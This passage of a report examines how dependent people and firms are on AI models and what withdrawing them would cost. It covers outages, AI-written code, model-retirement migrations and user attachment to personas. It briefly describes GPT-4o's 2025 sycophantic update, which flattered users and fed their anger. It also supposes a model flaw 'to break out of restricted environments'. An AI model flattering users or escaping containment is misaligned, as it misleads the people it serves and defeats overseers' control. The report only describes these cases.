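Most outages are too short to show what a real withdrawal would do. Outage.Report's *Is ChatGPT down?* lists 22 incidents in the year to early September 2026, averaging about an hour each. An hour is long enough to miss a deadline, but not to hire anyone, relearn a skill or move software to another model. Short outages may be getting more disruptive, however, as people hand over whole tasks. *OpenAI confirms ChatGPT service disruption. Here's what's happening* (Schenck, 2026) reports that a disruption on 1 December 2026 affected Dots, OpenAI's personal agents, as well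 as ordinary chats. Someone whose agent stops halfway through booking a trip may have more to sort out than someone waiting for an answer.

Users can also switch to a rival during an outage, which hides part of their dependence on AI in general. Switching was harder than usual on 3 September 2026, because ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, the chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, all failed on the same morning. Outages are common, but Walker (2026), in *Widespread AI outage underway*, calls it unusual for all three to go down together. Tiwari (2026), in *Global AI Blackout*, reports that Americans filed more than 35,000 complaints about ChatGPT alone. CircleID's *ChatGPT, Claude and Grok Suffer Overlapping Service Outages* reports that the companies have identified no common cause. The failures may have been a coincidence, or the three services may depend on something they share. Until the cause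 is known, it is hard to know how much protection a second chatbot provides.

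## Coding tools and developers who will not work without them

Programmers have handed more of their work to AI than most people have, so they would probably notice a withdrawal sooner. Companies and researchers have tried to measure how much of that work AI now does, but the best-known numbers are easy to misread.

### From autocomplete to agents

Programmers had an AI product for their daily work more than a year before ChatGPT. GitHub, the Microsoft-owned site where developers store and share code, released a preview of Copilot in 2021 and put it on general sale in 2022. Copilot began as autocomplete, suggesting the next few lines as a programmer typed. A programmer who lost it would have typed more but worked in much the same way.

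Chatbots could write longer pieces of code on request. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes the company's staff at this stage asking for short snippets and copying them into their own files. Agents such as Claude Code, which Anthropic released as a research preview in February 2025, made the copying unnecessary because they edit files themselves. By mid-2026, agents could also run the code and pass hours of work to other agents, while the programmer described what should change and checked the result.

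Claude Code runs from the command line, a plain text window, so its users have less need for the editing programs developers used to write and test code in. Microsoft makes one of the most popular of these editors, and its chief executive, Satya Nadella, said in November 2026 that the editor "kind of faded away" within about six months (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI-first product building is unforgiving’, says Satya Nadella*). He thinks it could come back, and developers have not had long to settle into working without it.

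### What each company counts

The large AI companies have all given figures for how much of their own code AI writes. They count different things.

| Company | Latest figure | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 75% | April 2026 | New code that AI generated and engineers approved |
| Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 | Lines added to production code that Anthropic can trace to Claude |
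| Anthropic | Over 90% | September 2026 | "Code contributions" |
| OpenAI | About 80% | Spring 2026 | A spoken remark with no stated method |
| Microsoft | "Maybe 20%, 30%" | April 2025 | A spoken estimate of the code in its repositories |

Google's *Cloud Next '26* (2026) says that 75% of the company's new code is AI-generated, up from 50% the previous autumn. The share was 25% in 2024, according to Semafor's *Google CEO says 75% of company's new code is AI-generated* (2026). Google does not define "AI-generated", so the figure may include lines that an engineer accepted from autocomplete.

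Anthropic explains its 80% figure most fully. The figure counts only lines that reached production, and it is conservative because the tracing misses some of Claude's work and the remainder includes code that other software generated automatically. Anthropic's leaders have said 90% or more, but they include scripts and experiments. The newer figure comes from Anthropic's October 2026 IPO filing, which Amplifying's *Claude Code* (2026) summarises. If "code contributions" covers more than production code, part of the rise since May comes from the change in definition.

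The OpenAI figure is the weakest. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) attributes it to Greg Brockman. But the quote in JBizNews' *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* is about coding tools going from 20% to 80% of "your code" in December, which sounds like a general remark about programmers. Sam Altman said earlier, according to techyes' *Sam Altman* (2025), that Codex users write almost all new code at OpenAI, but that would include any code they still type by hand.

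Nadella's estimate was about code "inside of our repos" (Tom's Hardware, *Microsoft's CEO reveals that AI writes up to 30% of its code*). Taken literally, that includes decades of old code, which would make it a far more demanding measure than Google's. He gave the estimate in April 2025 (The Express Tribune, *AI now writes up to 30% of Microsoft’s code*, 2025), before most of the growth in agents.

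Boris Cherny, who runs Claude Code, said in January 2026 that AI had written all his code for more than two months (Nolan, 2026, *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100%*). Few programmers are in a position like his.

### Independent estimates

Outsiders without access to these companies' internal data can still examine public code. Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025), in *Who is using AI to code?*, trained a classifier to recognise AI-written functions (small, self-contained blocks of a program). They collected Python functions that people had written, mostly in 2018, before capable models existed. To create a matching AI version of each, they had one language model describe the function in English and a second write a new function from the description. Given one human-written and one AI-written function, the classifier scores the AI-written one as more likely to be AI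 about 96% of the time.

A study of 31 million functions from GitHub found that by December 2024, AI was writing about 30% of new Python functions by US contributors, compared with 24% in Germany and 12% in China. The US share jumped after the Copilot preview, after ChatGPT's launch and again after GPT-4. Newcomers to GitHub used AI for 41% of their code, compared with 28% for experienced users. The study covers only open-source Python and ends just before agents became widely used.

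Researchers studying agents instead mostly count the signatures that agents leave on commits, which are saved sets of changes to a project. Claude Code, for example, normally adds a line crediting Claude to each commit. METR (2026), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, mentions that Claude Code authored about 4% of GitHub commits. That figure probably comes from *Claude Code is the Inflection Point* (O'Laughlin, Eliahou Ontiveros and Nanos, 2026), which counts only public commits and predicts a share above 20% by the end of the year.

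That forecast is hard to check. Amplifying counted 3.2 million public commits with Claude's signature in the week to 8 November 2026, a little over 1% of the 275 million weekly commits that Anthropic says GitHub was handling by mid-2026. But the GitHub total may include private projects, where outsiders can't count signatures.

Many studies identify Claude Code commits only by looking for Claude's own account, which misses most of them. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) combined several detection methods and found 850,157 commits up to late 2025, compared with 28,154 from the account alone. Even the larger number is a minimum. *Agentic Much?* (Robbes and colleagues, 2026) counted projects instead of commits and found traces of coding agents in between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects by February 2026.

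Surveys give the highest independent figures. In one by the toolmaker JetBrains, developers said AI generates 47% of their code (Cross, *AI-Generated Code Hits 47% of All New Code*, 2026). In another, the average estimate for 2025 was 42%, but that included code AI had "significantly assisted" (EconoTimes, *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code*, 2026). Both figures are based on people's guesses about their own work. Nobody has measured the share for the whole industry, but nearly half seems plausible for professionals, and a much higher share for the AI companies.

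### Finished code runs without the model

A high share of AI-written code is not, by itself, good evidence of dependence on AI. Suppose Claude wrote every line of a company's payroll program. The program does not use Claude when it runs, so staff would still be paid if Anthropic switched Claude off. A program that sends each customer's question to a model would stop working as soon as the model was withdrawn, even if people had written all of its code.

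The share of code written by AI can also rise without people writing any less. Anthropic's typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. If Claude wrote 80% of that, the other 20% would still be 1.6 times everything the engineer produced in 2024. Some of the code not written by Claude is automatically generated, and many engineers there have clearly stopped writing code by hand. But the percentage alone doesn't show whether a team has stopped programming or still programs as before and has added a lot of AI code.

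Daniotti and colleagues found that a developer who went from using no AI to having it write 30% of their functions, the US average, made only 2.4% more commits. They accept that their method is not ideal for showing cause and effect, and experiments with the same early tools have usually found larger gains. Still, AI could write almost a third of functions in 2024 while raising output by far less than a third.

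A team that loses its AI coding tools keeps everything it has already built, but has to do its remaining work without them.

### METR's experiments

METR has twice tried to measure how much AI tools speed up developers. In its first experiment, from February to June 2025, experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do on their own projects, and METR randomly allowed or forbade AI for each one. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), which suggests that taking the tools away would have saved time.

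METR began a second experiment in August 2025, when agents had improved and many more developers were using them. Its 57 developers, ten of them from the first study, worked on more than 800 tasks across 143 code repositories. With AI, tasks took an estimated 18% less time for the returning developers (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and 4% less for the new ones (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero, so AI may have had no effect on either group's speed.

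A task that takes 18% less time with AI would take about 22% more time if the AI were withdrawn. Converted the same way, the interval for the returning developers runs from 8% less time to 61% more.

METR considers these results unreliable, mainly because some developers and tasks were missing from the study. More developers than before were unwilling to do half their work without AI, and some did not join. Of those who did, 30% to 50% said they had held back tasks they did not want to do without AI. One described avoiding jobs that AI could finish in two hours but that would otherwise take 20. Another compared working without AI to crossing a city on foot after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers also left tasks unfinished when METR randomly assigned them to be done without AI, and one finished none of those tasks. Others ran several agents at once and could not say how long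 any single task had taken.

The missing tasks are the ones on which a withdrawal would hurt most, so METR thinks its estimates probably understate AI's benefit. But METR had also cut pay from $150 an hour to $50, which probably kept some people and tasks out of the experiment. Based on interviews and surveys, METR believes they were missing mainly because of rising expectations of AI, but the experiment can't separate that effect from the effect of the pay cut.

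Press reports made the refusals sound much more widespread than they were. The Next Web's *Developers won't work without AI anymore* (2026) said that METR could not repeat its study because developers refused to take part. METR did run the study, and 57 people agreed to work without AI on a random selection of their tasks. METR judged that the problem affected "a minority share of developers and of tasks", though that minority probably included the heaviest AI users.

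The refusals are also better evidence of reluctance than of inability. The developers had a median of ten years' experience, and $50 an hour may be too little to persuade developers that experienced to spend a weekend on tedious work. The developer who would need 20 hours still knows how to do the work. In a real withdrawal nobody could opt out, and most of these developers would presumably complain but keep working, more slowly. Programmers who learned the job using AI might not manage as well.

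### How much output would fall

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, studied 718 firms that adopted AI coding tools at different times. Both autocomplete-style assistants and agents made people code faster, but the firms' output did not rise as much. With agents, the delay moved to code review, where a colleague checks a change before it is added to the codebase. Reviews took longer, and more changes needed revision. Removing the agents would slow coding but also shorten the queue for review, so output should fall by less than coding speed.

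Some companies can't identify much output they would lose by giving up AI coding tools. Uber spent its whole 2026 budget for these tools in four months, Fortune (2026) reports. Uber's chief operating officer said the spending had brought no measurable increase in projects or productivity, according to The Next Web.

AI developers would lose far more. In a March 2026 survey of 130 Anthropic research staff, the median respondent estimated producing about four times as much with the company's Mythos Preview model as with no AI. Anthropic thinks the real figure was somewhat lower, since people tend to overestimate this. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation was running 3.1 eight-hour days of agent work for every day of human work.

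OpenAI also reports that fewer researchers attend the sessions where several teams offer help with failing experiments, because agents now solve many of these problems. One team has stopped holding the sessions, and questions in a main internal support channel have declined. If the agents were withdrawn, researchers would again need help from colleagues, some of whom no longer organise it.

This gives AI companies a conflict of interest when deciding whether to withdraw a model. A company that finds a dangerous flaw in its best coding model may have to give up the tool that writes most of its software. It could withdraw the model from the public and keep using it internally, but some flaws, such as a tendency to break out of restricted environments, would make internal use unsafe too.

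### Code that nobody on the team understands

Finished software still needs upkeep when someone finds a security hole, a tax rate changes, or a supplier replaces a system that the program connects to. The harm from losing a coding tool might therefore go unnoticed in the first week but become serious in the first emergency, when an engineer has to repair code that no person wrote and perhaps nobody has read closely.

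Agents also make withdrawal harder by increasing the amount of code a team has to maintain. A team of ten might spend four people's time on upkeep, then use agents to triple the size of its software over two years, with the agents also doing most of the upkeep. If the work of maintaining software by hand grows in proportion to its size, the team would need twelve people for upkeep alone without the agents. Losing them would leave the team worse off than before it adopted them, even if all ten engineers were still there and as skilled as ever. The programmer James Shore, quoted in The Next Web, similarly argues that a team that writes code twice as fast needs to halve the cost of maintaining it, or the extra upkeep will cancel out the gain.

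It is harder to establish how much AI-written code people understand. Amplifying found that 96.3% of the Claude Code changes that went into public projects in September and October 2026 had no review on record. In a smaller sample from July and August, half went in within 38 minutes. Many of these projects probably belong to one person, who has no colleague to ask and may have read the code before submitting it. But even in projects that are company-owned or have attracted some public interest, someone other than the author had reviewed only 30.5% of the changes.

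Large companies have more checks, and Google says engineers approve all the AI-generated code counted in its 75% figure. But approving a change takes less understanding than writing it. One Anthropic employee said that on days when everything breaks, "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore". Anthropic now also uses Claude to check proposed changes for bugs before merging them. If Anthropic lost Claude, it would lose help with both writing and reviewing code, just when its engineers had the most unfamiliar code to maintain.

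Companies have always inherited unfamiliar code from people who left, and engineers learn to work it out. AI-written code may even be easier to take over if it comes with clear explanations and tests. Many of Anthropic's staff think Claude's code is now about as good as their own, including in how easily another engineer can build on it. The Next Web cites a vendor's finding that AI code contains 1.7 times as many problems as human code, but the vendor sells tools for reviewing AI code.

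What a team can do without the tool would be a better test of its dependence than the share of its code written by AI. A manager could pick a recent fault in an important program and ask an engineer to find and repair it with every AI tool switched off. A high share of AI-written code is little cause for worry if the repair takes an afternoon. But if nobody can do it in a week, the company depends on AI to keep that program running, even though the program itself never calls a model.

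### Microsoft takes away Claude Code

On 14 May 2026, Microsoft told thousands of engineers in the division responsible for Windows, Outlook and Teams that it was cancelling most of their Claude Code licences by 30 June, according to the Miami Herald's *Microsoft CEO sends a blunt message to IT workers* (2026). Fortune describes Claude Code as a tool the engineers "had come to rely on" and attributes the cancellation to the scale of use and the resulting cost.

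The engineers had 47 days' notice and a named substitute, GitHub Copilot, which by then had its own agent. Microsoft also sells Copilot, so it had more reason than most customers to accept some disruption. Its decision shows that a large software company considered one popular coding agent, Claude Code, replaceable within seven weeks, little more than a year after it first appeared. The decision is much weaker evidence about losing every coding agent at once, because Copilot can read and change code that Claude Code wrote, so Microsoft's engineers never had to maintain that code by themselves.

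## How software becomes tied to one model version, and what retirement costs

When a provider withdraws a model, developers whose software calls it have to choose another and adapt their software to it, which can take much more work than replacing one model name with another.

Suppose a company uses a model through an API to answer customers' questions. When a customer asks why a refund hasn't arrived, the company's software searches ten million stored documents for the most relevant ones and adds them to a prompt, the written instructions sent to the model with each request. The model may use the software to look up the customer's order, and then replies in a fixed format that the software can read. The company has written 40 prompts for different jobs, such as sorting complaints and drafting refund letters.

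### What has to change with the model

The smallest job in switching models is replacing the old model's name. *When the Model Retires* (Kim, 2026) studied thousands of changes that developers made to public GitHub projects to move them off retired models. In 94% of these changes, the developers had written the model's name into the source code instead of a settings file. The true share is probably lower, since a developer who only edits a private setting leaves no trace on GitHub. A new model may also reject old settings. The October 2026 version of Anthropic's API removed "temperature", which controls how random a model's answers are. A request that still includes it gets an error.

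Prompts take longer, because engineers write them by trial and error until one particular model does what they want. Tursio, a company whose software turns plain questions into database searches, built its product on an early version of GPT-4. *Prompt Migration* (Tripathi, Nema and colleagues, 2025) describes how the old model guessed much of what the prompts left out, while GPT-4.1 followed instructions more literally. When a user asked how something had changed "over time", GPT-4.1 didn't put the results in order, because the prompt didn't include that instruction. Tursio had to add rules that its engineers hadn't needed to write for the old model.

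The programs that read a model's replies can fail too. GPT-4.5 sometimes added remarks such as "could not find", which Tursio's software could not interpret. Verint, which sells customer-service software, needed replies in XML, a format that marks each part of a text with tags. According to *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (Casey, Roberts and colleagues, 2026), Verint rejected two of OpenAI's open-weight models because they could not produce XML consistently.

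Tool calls, which let a model use other software, depend on exact names. When Google replaced the preview version of its Antigravity agent in September 2026, it renamed most of the built-in tools and changed how the agent edits files. Developers who ran those tools on their own machines had 18 days to adapt.

Small changes in a model matter more for agents because they call the model many times for one task. Tursio's software makes an average of 33 calls to answer one question. If a new model got each call right 99.9% of the time and any mistake spoiled the answer, about 3% of answers would still be wrong. Changing the model can also change how an agent behaves. *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition* (2026) found that swapping the underlying model changed agents' rate of compliance under pressure by up to 3.3 percentage points.

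Some companies fine-tune a model, which means training it further on their own examples. They cannot move the result to another model because it consists of adjustments to one model's parameters. To switch, a company has to keep its examples and train again with a provider that still offers fine-tuning. OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions together with the model they came from. Its self-serve customers who can still train new versions will lose that option on 6 January 2027, and GPT-4.1 shuts down eight days later. Customers of Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud, can keep using fine-tuned versions of GPT-4.1 until October 2027.

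The company's document search relies on embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent what a text means. Texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. Embeddings from different models are not comparable, so if the embedding model is withdrawn, the company must recompute the embeddings for all ten million documents before the search works again. The embedding model is usually separate from the model that writes the answers, so losing the answering model leaves the search intact. Losing the provider may break both the search and the answers.

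The last step is approval. Verint's staff consider only models that have passed checks for bias, privacy, licensing, cost and availability in every region where customers' data must stay, which eliminated many candidates. Public agencies may have even less flexibility. Microsoft's government clouds typically offer one version of a model at a time, and when a new version arrives, the two overlap for 30 days. Military systems can be even harder to move, as the Pentagon found with the workflows it had built in Maven.

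### How well prompts carry over

In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?* (2023), the best-known early study of changing models, Chen, Zaharia and Zou asked the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4 whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and told them to reason step by step. Accuracy fell from 84% to 51%, about what guessing would achieve. The June version had stopped writing out its reasoning and called almost every number composite. Over the same period, the cheaper GPT-3.5 improved from 50% to 76%.

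The result shows a change in behaviour more clearly than a loss of ability. The March version scored 60% without the instruction to reason, so most of the fall came because the new version did not follow that instruction, as the old one had. A company whose prompt relied on the instruction would have seen the same fall either way.

In 2023, providers often changed models without announcing it. *(Why) Is My Prompt Getting Worse?* (Ma, Yang and Kästner, 2023) argued that these silent updates, along with scheduled retirements, forced developers to keep adapting. Developers can now usually choose a version that stays fixed until its retirement date. This prevents unexpected changes before that date, but developers then have to do all the adapting by a single deadline.

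Recent studies mostly find that prompts transfer fairly well on average. The best prompt for one model is often not the best for another, even within a family, according to earlier work cited in *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026), but the loss can be small. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026) tested prompts optimised for one model on others, using a logical inference test and 11 models. Accuracy was 1.4% lower on average than with the receiving model's ordinary prompt. Tursio's old prompts passed 98% of its tests on GPT-4.1 and 97.3% on GPT-4.5, and its rewritten prompts passed them all on GPT-4.1. Verint's engineers tried several ways of adapting their prompt to a new model, but none was clearly better than the unchanged prompt.

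A new model can score higher on average and still do worse on some questions, though. In *What Aggregate Scores Miss*, Xu and Wu (2026) asked GPT-5.4, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each of 900 test questions 50 times. They counted a newer model as reliably worse on a question if its rate of correct answers was at least 20 percentage points lower. GPT-5.5 had a higher average score than GPT-5.4 on all three of their tests, but it was reliably worse on between 5% and 8.3% of questions.

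They also found that between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the score for following instructions fell by 3.9 points under strict marking but by only 0.04 points under marking that allowed small formatting differences. A person reading the answers would hardly notice the change, but a program that expects an exact format might reject them.

Xu and Wu deliberately chose tests that the models sometimes failed, so answers to routine customer questions would probably change less. A new model can likely handle the great majority of an application's requests with the old prompts, and the main expense is finding the few percent it handles worse.

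### A worked estimate

The table gives estimates, not measurements, of the work of moving the imaginary support system, including its one fine-tuned model and its embeddings, to a new model. The estimates are based on the assumption that a quarter of the prompts need rewriting.

| Job | Assumption | Staff days |
|---|---|---|
| Model names and settings | One engineer | 2 |
| Checking prompts | 40 prompts, half a day each | 20 |
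| Rewriting prompts | 10 prompts, two days each | 20 |
| Grading test answers by hand | 2,000 answers, three minutes each | 13 |
| Output parsing and tool calls | Eight connections, a day each | 8 |
| Replacing the fine-tuned model | New training and tests | 15 |
| Rebuilding the document search | New embeddings and checks | 5 |
| Security and legal review | Staff time only | 10 |
| Gradual launch | Monitoring and fixes | 7 |
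| **Total** | | **100** |

At $800 a day, the 100 days of staff time would cost $80,000. Computing would add only $4,700. Embedding ten million documents of 1,000 tokens each, or 10 billion tokens in total, would cost $1,500 at $0.15 per million tokens. Running 200 test cases for each of the 40 prompts five times, on two candidate models, before and after the rewrite, would take 160,000 requests and cost $3,200 at two cents each.

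The total would fall to 65 days if every prompt carried over unchanged and the company had no fine-tuned model, and rise to 160 if all 40 prompts needed rewriting. Many applications are far simpler. The median change in Kim's sample was six added lines of code for an application that only sends prompts, 155 for one that also searches stored documents, and 693 for one with a fine-tuned model. But these counts don't include the time people spend testing or waiting for approval.

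With 60 days' notice, four people could finish the 100 days of work in about five weeks if the review didn't delay them. One person would need 20 weeks. If the model were withdrawn without notice, the four could change the names, settings, parsing and tool calls in two and a half days and put the system back online with mostly untested prompts. Recomputing the embeddings would take about a week at a million tokens a minute, and the company could use ordinary keyword search in the meantime. An approval process that takes a month could easily become the main cause of delay.

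### How long providers keep a model

The four main providers publish enough dates to calculate how often customers have to do this. For OpenAI and Anthropic, the table uses the dates in the models' names as release dates, which may differ slightly from the actual ones.

| Provider | Notice for standard models | Median time from release to retirement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | At least six months | About 20 months (20 models) |
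| Anthropic | At least 60 days | 14 months (11 models) |
| Google | An "earliest" date about a year after release | 12 months (nine models) |
| Microsoft | At least 60 days | 18 months (its stated rule) |

The OpenAI figure covers general-purpose text models with shutdown dates from October 2026 to April 2027. Those released in 2024 will have lasted 22 to 31 months, and those released in 2025 only 14 to 21. Part of this difference arises because the figure excludes any 2025 models that will last three years, since they have no shutdown dates yet. However, the lifetimes of Anthropic's models have clearly shortened. Claude 3 Haiku lasted 25 months, while the five models that Anthropic has released since February 2025 and already retired each lasted 12 to 14.

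At Anthropic's median, the imaginary company would spend about 86 staff days a year on migration, or roughly 40% of one employee's time. This work recurs for as long as the company builds on models, but it also helps with withdrawal, because a team that migrates every year should keep its tests current and know where its software calls the model.

Customers cannot always rely on the notice that providers promise. OpenAI announced on 14 October 2026 that it would shut down GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 three months later, although neither appears to belong to the specialised group of models that gets less than six months' notice. Google gave 11 days' notice before shutting down Gemini 3 Pro Preview in March 2026. Shutdown dates also depend on where a customer buys access. Google shut down the embedding model text-embedding-004 on its Gemini API in January 2026 after six weeks' notice, while its cloud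 service listed the same model as available until April 2027.

Longer notice also helps less than it seems to, because the best replacement may not exist yet when notice is given. In August 2026, OpenAI was telling GPT-5 users to move to GPT-5.6 Sol by December, but by November it recommended GPT-6.1 Sol instead. A customer who had started early would have tested a model that OpenAI no longer recommended. Microsoft gives this problem as its reason for naming a replacement only 90 to 120 days before retirement.

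### Four OpenAI retirements

OpenAI gave the shortest notice for its first Codex models, which wrote code and predate the current Codex product. It dates the announcement to 20 March 2023 and the shutdown to 23 March. But it later listed one of the four, code-davinci-002, as shutting down on 4 January 2024, so at least some users kept it for nine more months. A partial reversal like this is a relief to users, but they may then wait to see whether the provider enforces the next deadline.

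The retirement of chatgpt-4o-latest shows that a recommended replacement can itself be retired within months. The name gave developers the version of GPT-4o that ChatGPT used. OpenAI announced its end in November 2025 and shut it down on 17 February 2026, the month it also removed GPT-4o from the ChatGPT app, which upset many users. It told developers to use gpt-5.1-chat-latest and, according to VentureBeat's *OpenAI is ending API access to fan-favorite GPT-4o model in February 2026*, encouraged them to adopt GPT-5.1 for most new work. OpenAI shut down gpt-5.1-chat-latest on 23 July, so developers who had switched to it on the last day had to move again after five months. Those who mainly wanted GPT-4o's manner could have used one of its fixed versions, the last of which will work until January 2027.

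The Assistants API, an interface rather than a model, stored conversations and ran tools for developers, so leaving it meant rewriting parts of an application. OpenAI announced the shutdown a year ahead, when the replacement had already been available for five months. Kim found that only 13% of migrations came after the shutdown in August 2026, a far smaller share than for any model. The long notice probably helped, but developers may also have planned ahead because they could see they would have to rewrite code.

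OpenAI's video model Sora 2 is the closest case to a withdrawal without a substitute. OpenAI named no replacement when it announced the model's end in March 2026. Customers who used Sora 2 through Microsoft expected to lose it even sooner. One startup wrote in a forum post, *Azure OpenAI is prematurely cutting off support for Sora 2 too early*, that it paid with credits only Microsoft accepted and could not afford to buy access directly from OpenAI, though its software might have worked elsewhere.

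### Most fixes come after the shutdown

Kim estimates that 82% of migrations away from retired models came after the shutdown date. The median migration came 39 days after shutdown. Popular projects did no better than obscure ones, and projects that had been through a retirement before were no more likely to move in time.

The figure overstates how many users are unprepared when a model is retired. Kim left out anyone who had moved more than a month before the announcement, and found projects partly by searching for words such as "deprecated" and "model_not_found", which favours people who had run into trouble. Many public projects are also hobbies that nobody depends on. Among the later migrations that two reviewers checked by hand, only 40% were repairs to a working product, and 45% were planned changes with no sign of a failure. That would make clear repairs about a third of all migrations.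 Still, there were 25 times as many fixes in the week after each of three Anthropic retirements as in a normal week.

Kim calculates that the odds of migrating late fall by about 60% each time the notice period doubles. This result depends heavily on the Assistants API. Among models with about six months' notice, the share of late migrations still ranged from 59% to 97%.

Several developers learned of the retirement only from the error message, and warnings sometimes went to a contractor who had set up the account. In other cases the software hid the failure. One application for identifying dog breeds answered "Golden Retriever" every time because its programmers had set that as the response to an error.

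People who build on a product that uses a model hear about the model's retirement less directly. Make, a service for connecting apps without writing code, told customers in *Anthropic Claude model deprecations on June 15, 2026* that any automated workflow using Claude Sonnet 4 or Claude Opus 4 would fail after that date. Each customer had to find and change the affected steps. An AI developer that needed to withdraw a model urgently might not know who many of these users are.

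### Software that makes models interchangeable

A company can reduce this work by putting a layer of software, such as LiteLLM or OpenRouter, between its application and the models. The layer translates each request into the format the chosen provider expects, so engineers can change models in one place. It can also send requests to a second model when the first one fails.

The layer would restore some kind of answer within minutes, but it can't rewrite prompts, grade answers, retrain a fine-tuned model or get legal approval. In the worked example, it would save at most the ten days the company spends on names, settings, parsing and tool calls.

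Only about 3% of the migrations in Kim's study involved an application that already had such a layer. Of those, 70% still came after the shutdown, compared with 72% of the rest. Kim concludes that a layer makes the fix smaller, but the median fix added 20 lines with a layer and eight without one. Applications with layers are probably more complex, so the comparison doesn't show how much work a layer saves.

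A backup model is much more useful if developers have already tested it. In about 16% of migrations with a named destination, developers added another provider alongside the original. Keeping two models ready lets developers do much of the migration work before either is withdrawn, but they must repeat the tests whenever either model or any prompt changes.

Providers can also switch customers to a newer model themselves. On 8 October 2026, Google deprecated Gemini 3.7 Flash, eight weeks after its release, and began sending requests for it to Gemini 3.8 Flash automatically. Microsoft had also automatically upgraded many customers from GPT-4o to GPT-5.1 in March 2026. Automatic rerouting is the fastest way to keep customers' software running after a withdrawal, but it brings back the silent changes of 2023. For a hospital or a bank, an answer from an unapproved model may be worse than an error.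 Microsoft lets customers refuse the upgrade, but their software then stops working on the retirement date.

### Why an emergency withdrawal would be harder

Providers have shut down models used by thousands of applications without a crisis, but they choose favourable conditions for doing so. In September 2025, for instance, OpenAI described the models it was about to retire as having "declining usage". But a dangerous flaw could appear in a new model just as customers are moving to it.

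The replacement in a routine retirement is also usually better. Verint was replacing Claude 3 Haiku, a small model about two years old, and found several models that answered more accurately. For most of the work it chose the open-weight Qwen3-32B, which was also cheaper and faster. A company that lost the best model on the market would have to accept a worse one, and some tasks might no longer be possible. If the provider's other models shared the flaw, customers would have to turn to rival suppliers, who might not have enough capacity for all of them at once. In Kim's study, only 8% of migrations went to a different provider, so most developers have little practice switching providers.

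Customers would probably react faster to the sudden withdrawal of a leading model than they do to a retirement, because the withdrawal would be in the news. Among the late fixes that Kim studied, only 27% arrived within a month of the shutdown, even though most were a few lines long and the replacement was ready. That delay seems to have come mainly from inattention. But large applications would still need weeks of testing.

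An older model could be a useful fallback if the provider has kept it. Anthropic has committed to preserving the weights (trained parameters) of its retired models for the long term and hopes to make past models publicly available again, so its retirements are reversible in principle. If a flaw appeared only in the newest models, Anthropic could bring back an earlier one that already worked with customers' old prompts. That would require spare computing capacity, however, and Anthropic retires models to free capacity for new ones.

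## Attachment to AI personas and the backlash when they are withdrawn

A developer who loses a model can test whether another does the same job, but such tests are little help to someone who has confided in one chatbot every evening for a year and wants it back, even if another gives equally good answers. Only a small minority of users are this attached, but user protests have made two companies restore something they had withdrawn.

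### How attachment forms

People can get attached to a chatbot's manner only if it stays fairly steady. GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days from May 2024, longer than any other except the original, according to Wu's *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026). ChatGPT could also remember earlier conversations, so people built a shared history with it. Wu studied social media posts by people who wanted to keep GPT-4o. Of the posts that gave personal support or shared history as a reason, 63% also mentioned trust or an emotional bond.

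People can grow more attached to an AI even as they enjoy talking to it less. *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025) reports an experiment in which people talked to AI models over a month, with some models adjusted to be more relationship-seeking. One measure of attachment was how sad participants felt each week when the conversations ended. Sadness rose by about two percentage points a week, and faster with the relationship-seeking models, while the conversations became less appealing. A company that tracks only how much people like its product could miss their growing attachment.

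Training can also reward the warmth that people get attached to. During one stage of training, developers score a model's answers and adjust it to produce more high-scoring ones. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the scoring, and that such ratings can favour agreeable answers. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger and doubts. Users in a small trial had liked it, though some expert testers thought it seemed slightly off. OpenAI began to undo the update three days after finishing the release, but The Decoder's *OpenAI kills the AI model users loved too much* reports that the earlier version it restored was still sycophantic.

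### Replika's update of February 2023

Replika is an app that lets people talk to an AI companion as a friend, mentor, partner or spouse. Roughly half of its users had a romantic relationship with their companion. In February 2023, after an order from Italy's data protection authority, its developer, Luka, removed erotic role-play for users worldwide without warning. Companions that had flirted the day before now answered "let's change the subject".

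*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) describes users who wrote of heartbreak and sexual rejection. Moderators of a Reddit forum posted links to suicide prevention hotlines. On 24 March, seven weeks after the Italian order, Luka let users go back to the old version, but only if they had joined before 1 February.

De Freitas and colleagues compared 3,072 Replika forum posts from before the update with 9,721 from the weeks after it. Negative posts rose from about 23 to 141 a day and positive ones from 24 to 60, although many of the apparently joyful posts were jokes or fond memories of the old companion. Posts mentioning mental health problems rose from 4 to 63 (0.13% to 0.65% of the total), and posts mentioning refunds rose from 3 to 321.

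The share of negative posts did not rise similarly in the same period of 2022, so the update was very probably the cause. But people who post in these forums are among the keenest users, and the mental health count relies on a list of phrases. The count is evidence that some people were badly distressed, but it doesn't measure what share of Replika's users were.

One research team surveyed Replika users twice about their attachment to the companion. In the first survey, 101 users rated it above a close friend but below a close family member for closeness, support and satisfaction. In the second, 120 users rated how much they would mourn losing Replika, a favourite brand or a pet, on a scale from 0 to 100. The averages were 64 for Replika, 47 for the brand and 75 for the pet. However, they expected to be about as disappointed by losing a favourite app or car as by losing Replika. Both surveys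 recruited from Replika's online communities, so typical users may be less attached.

### Why a better model may not replace the old one

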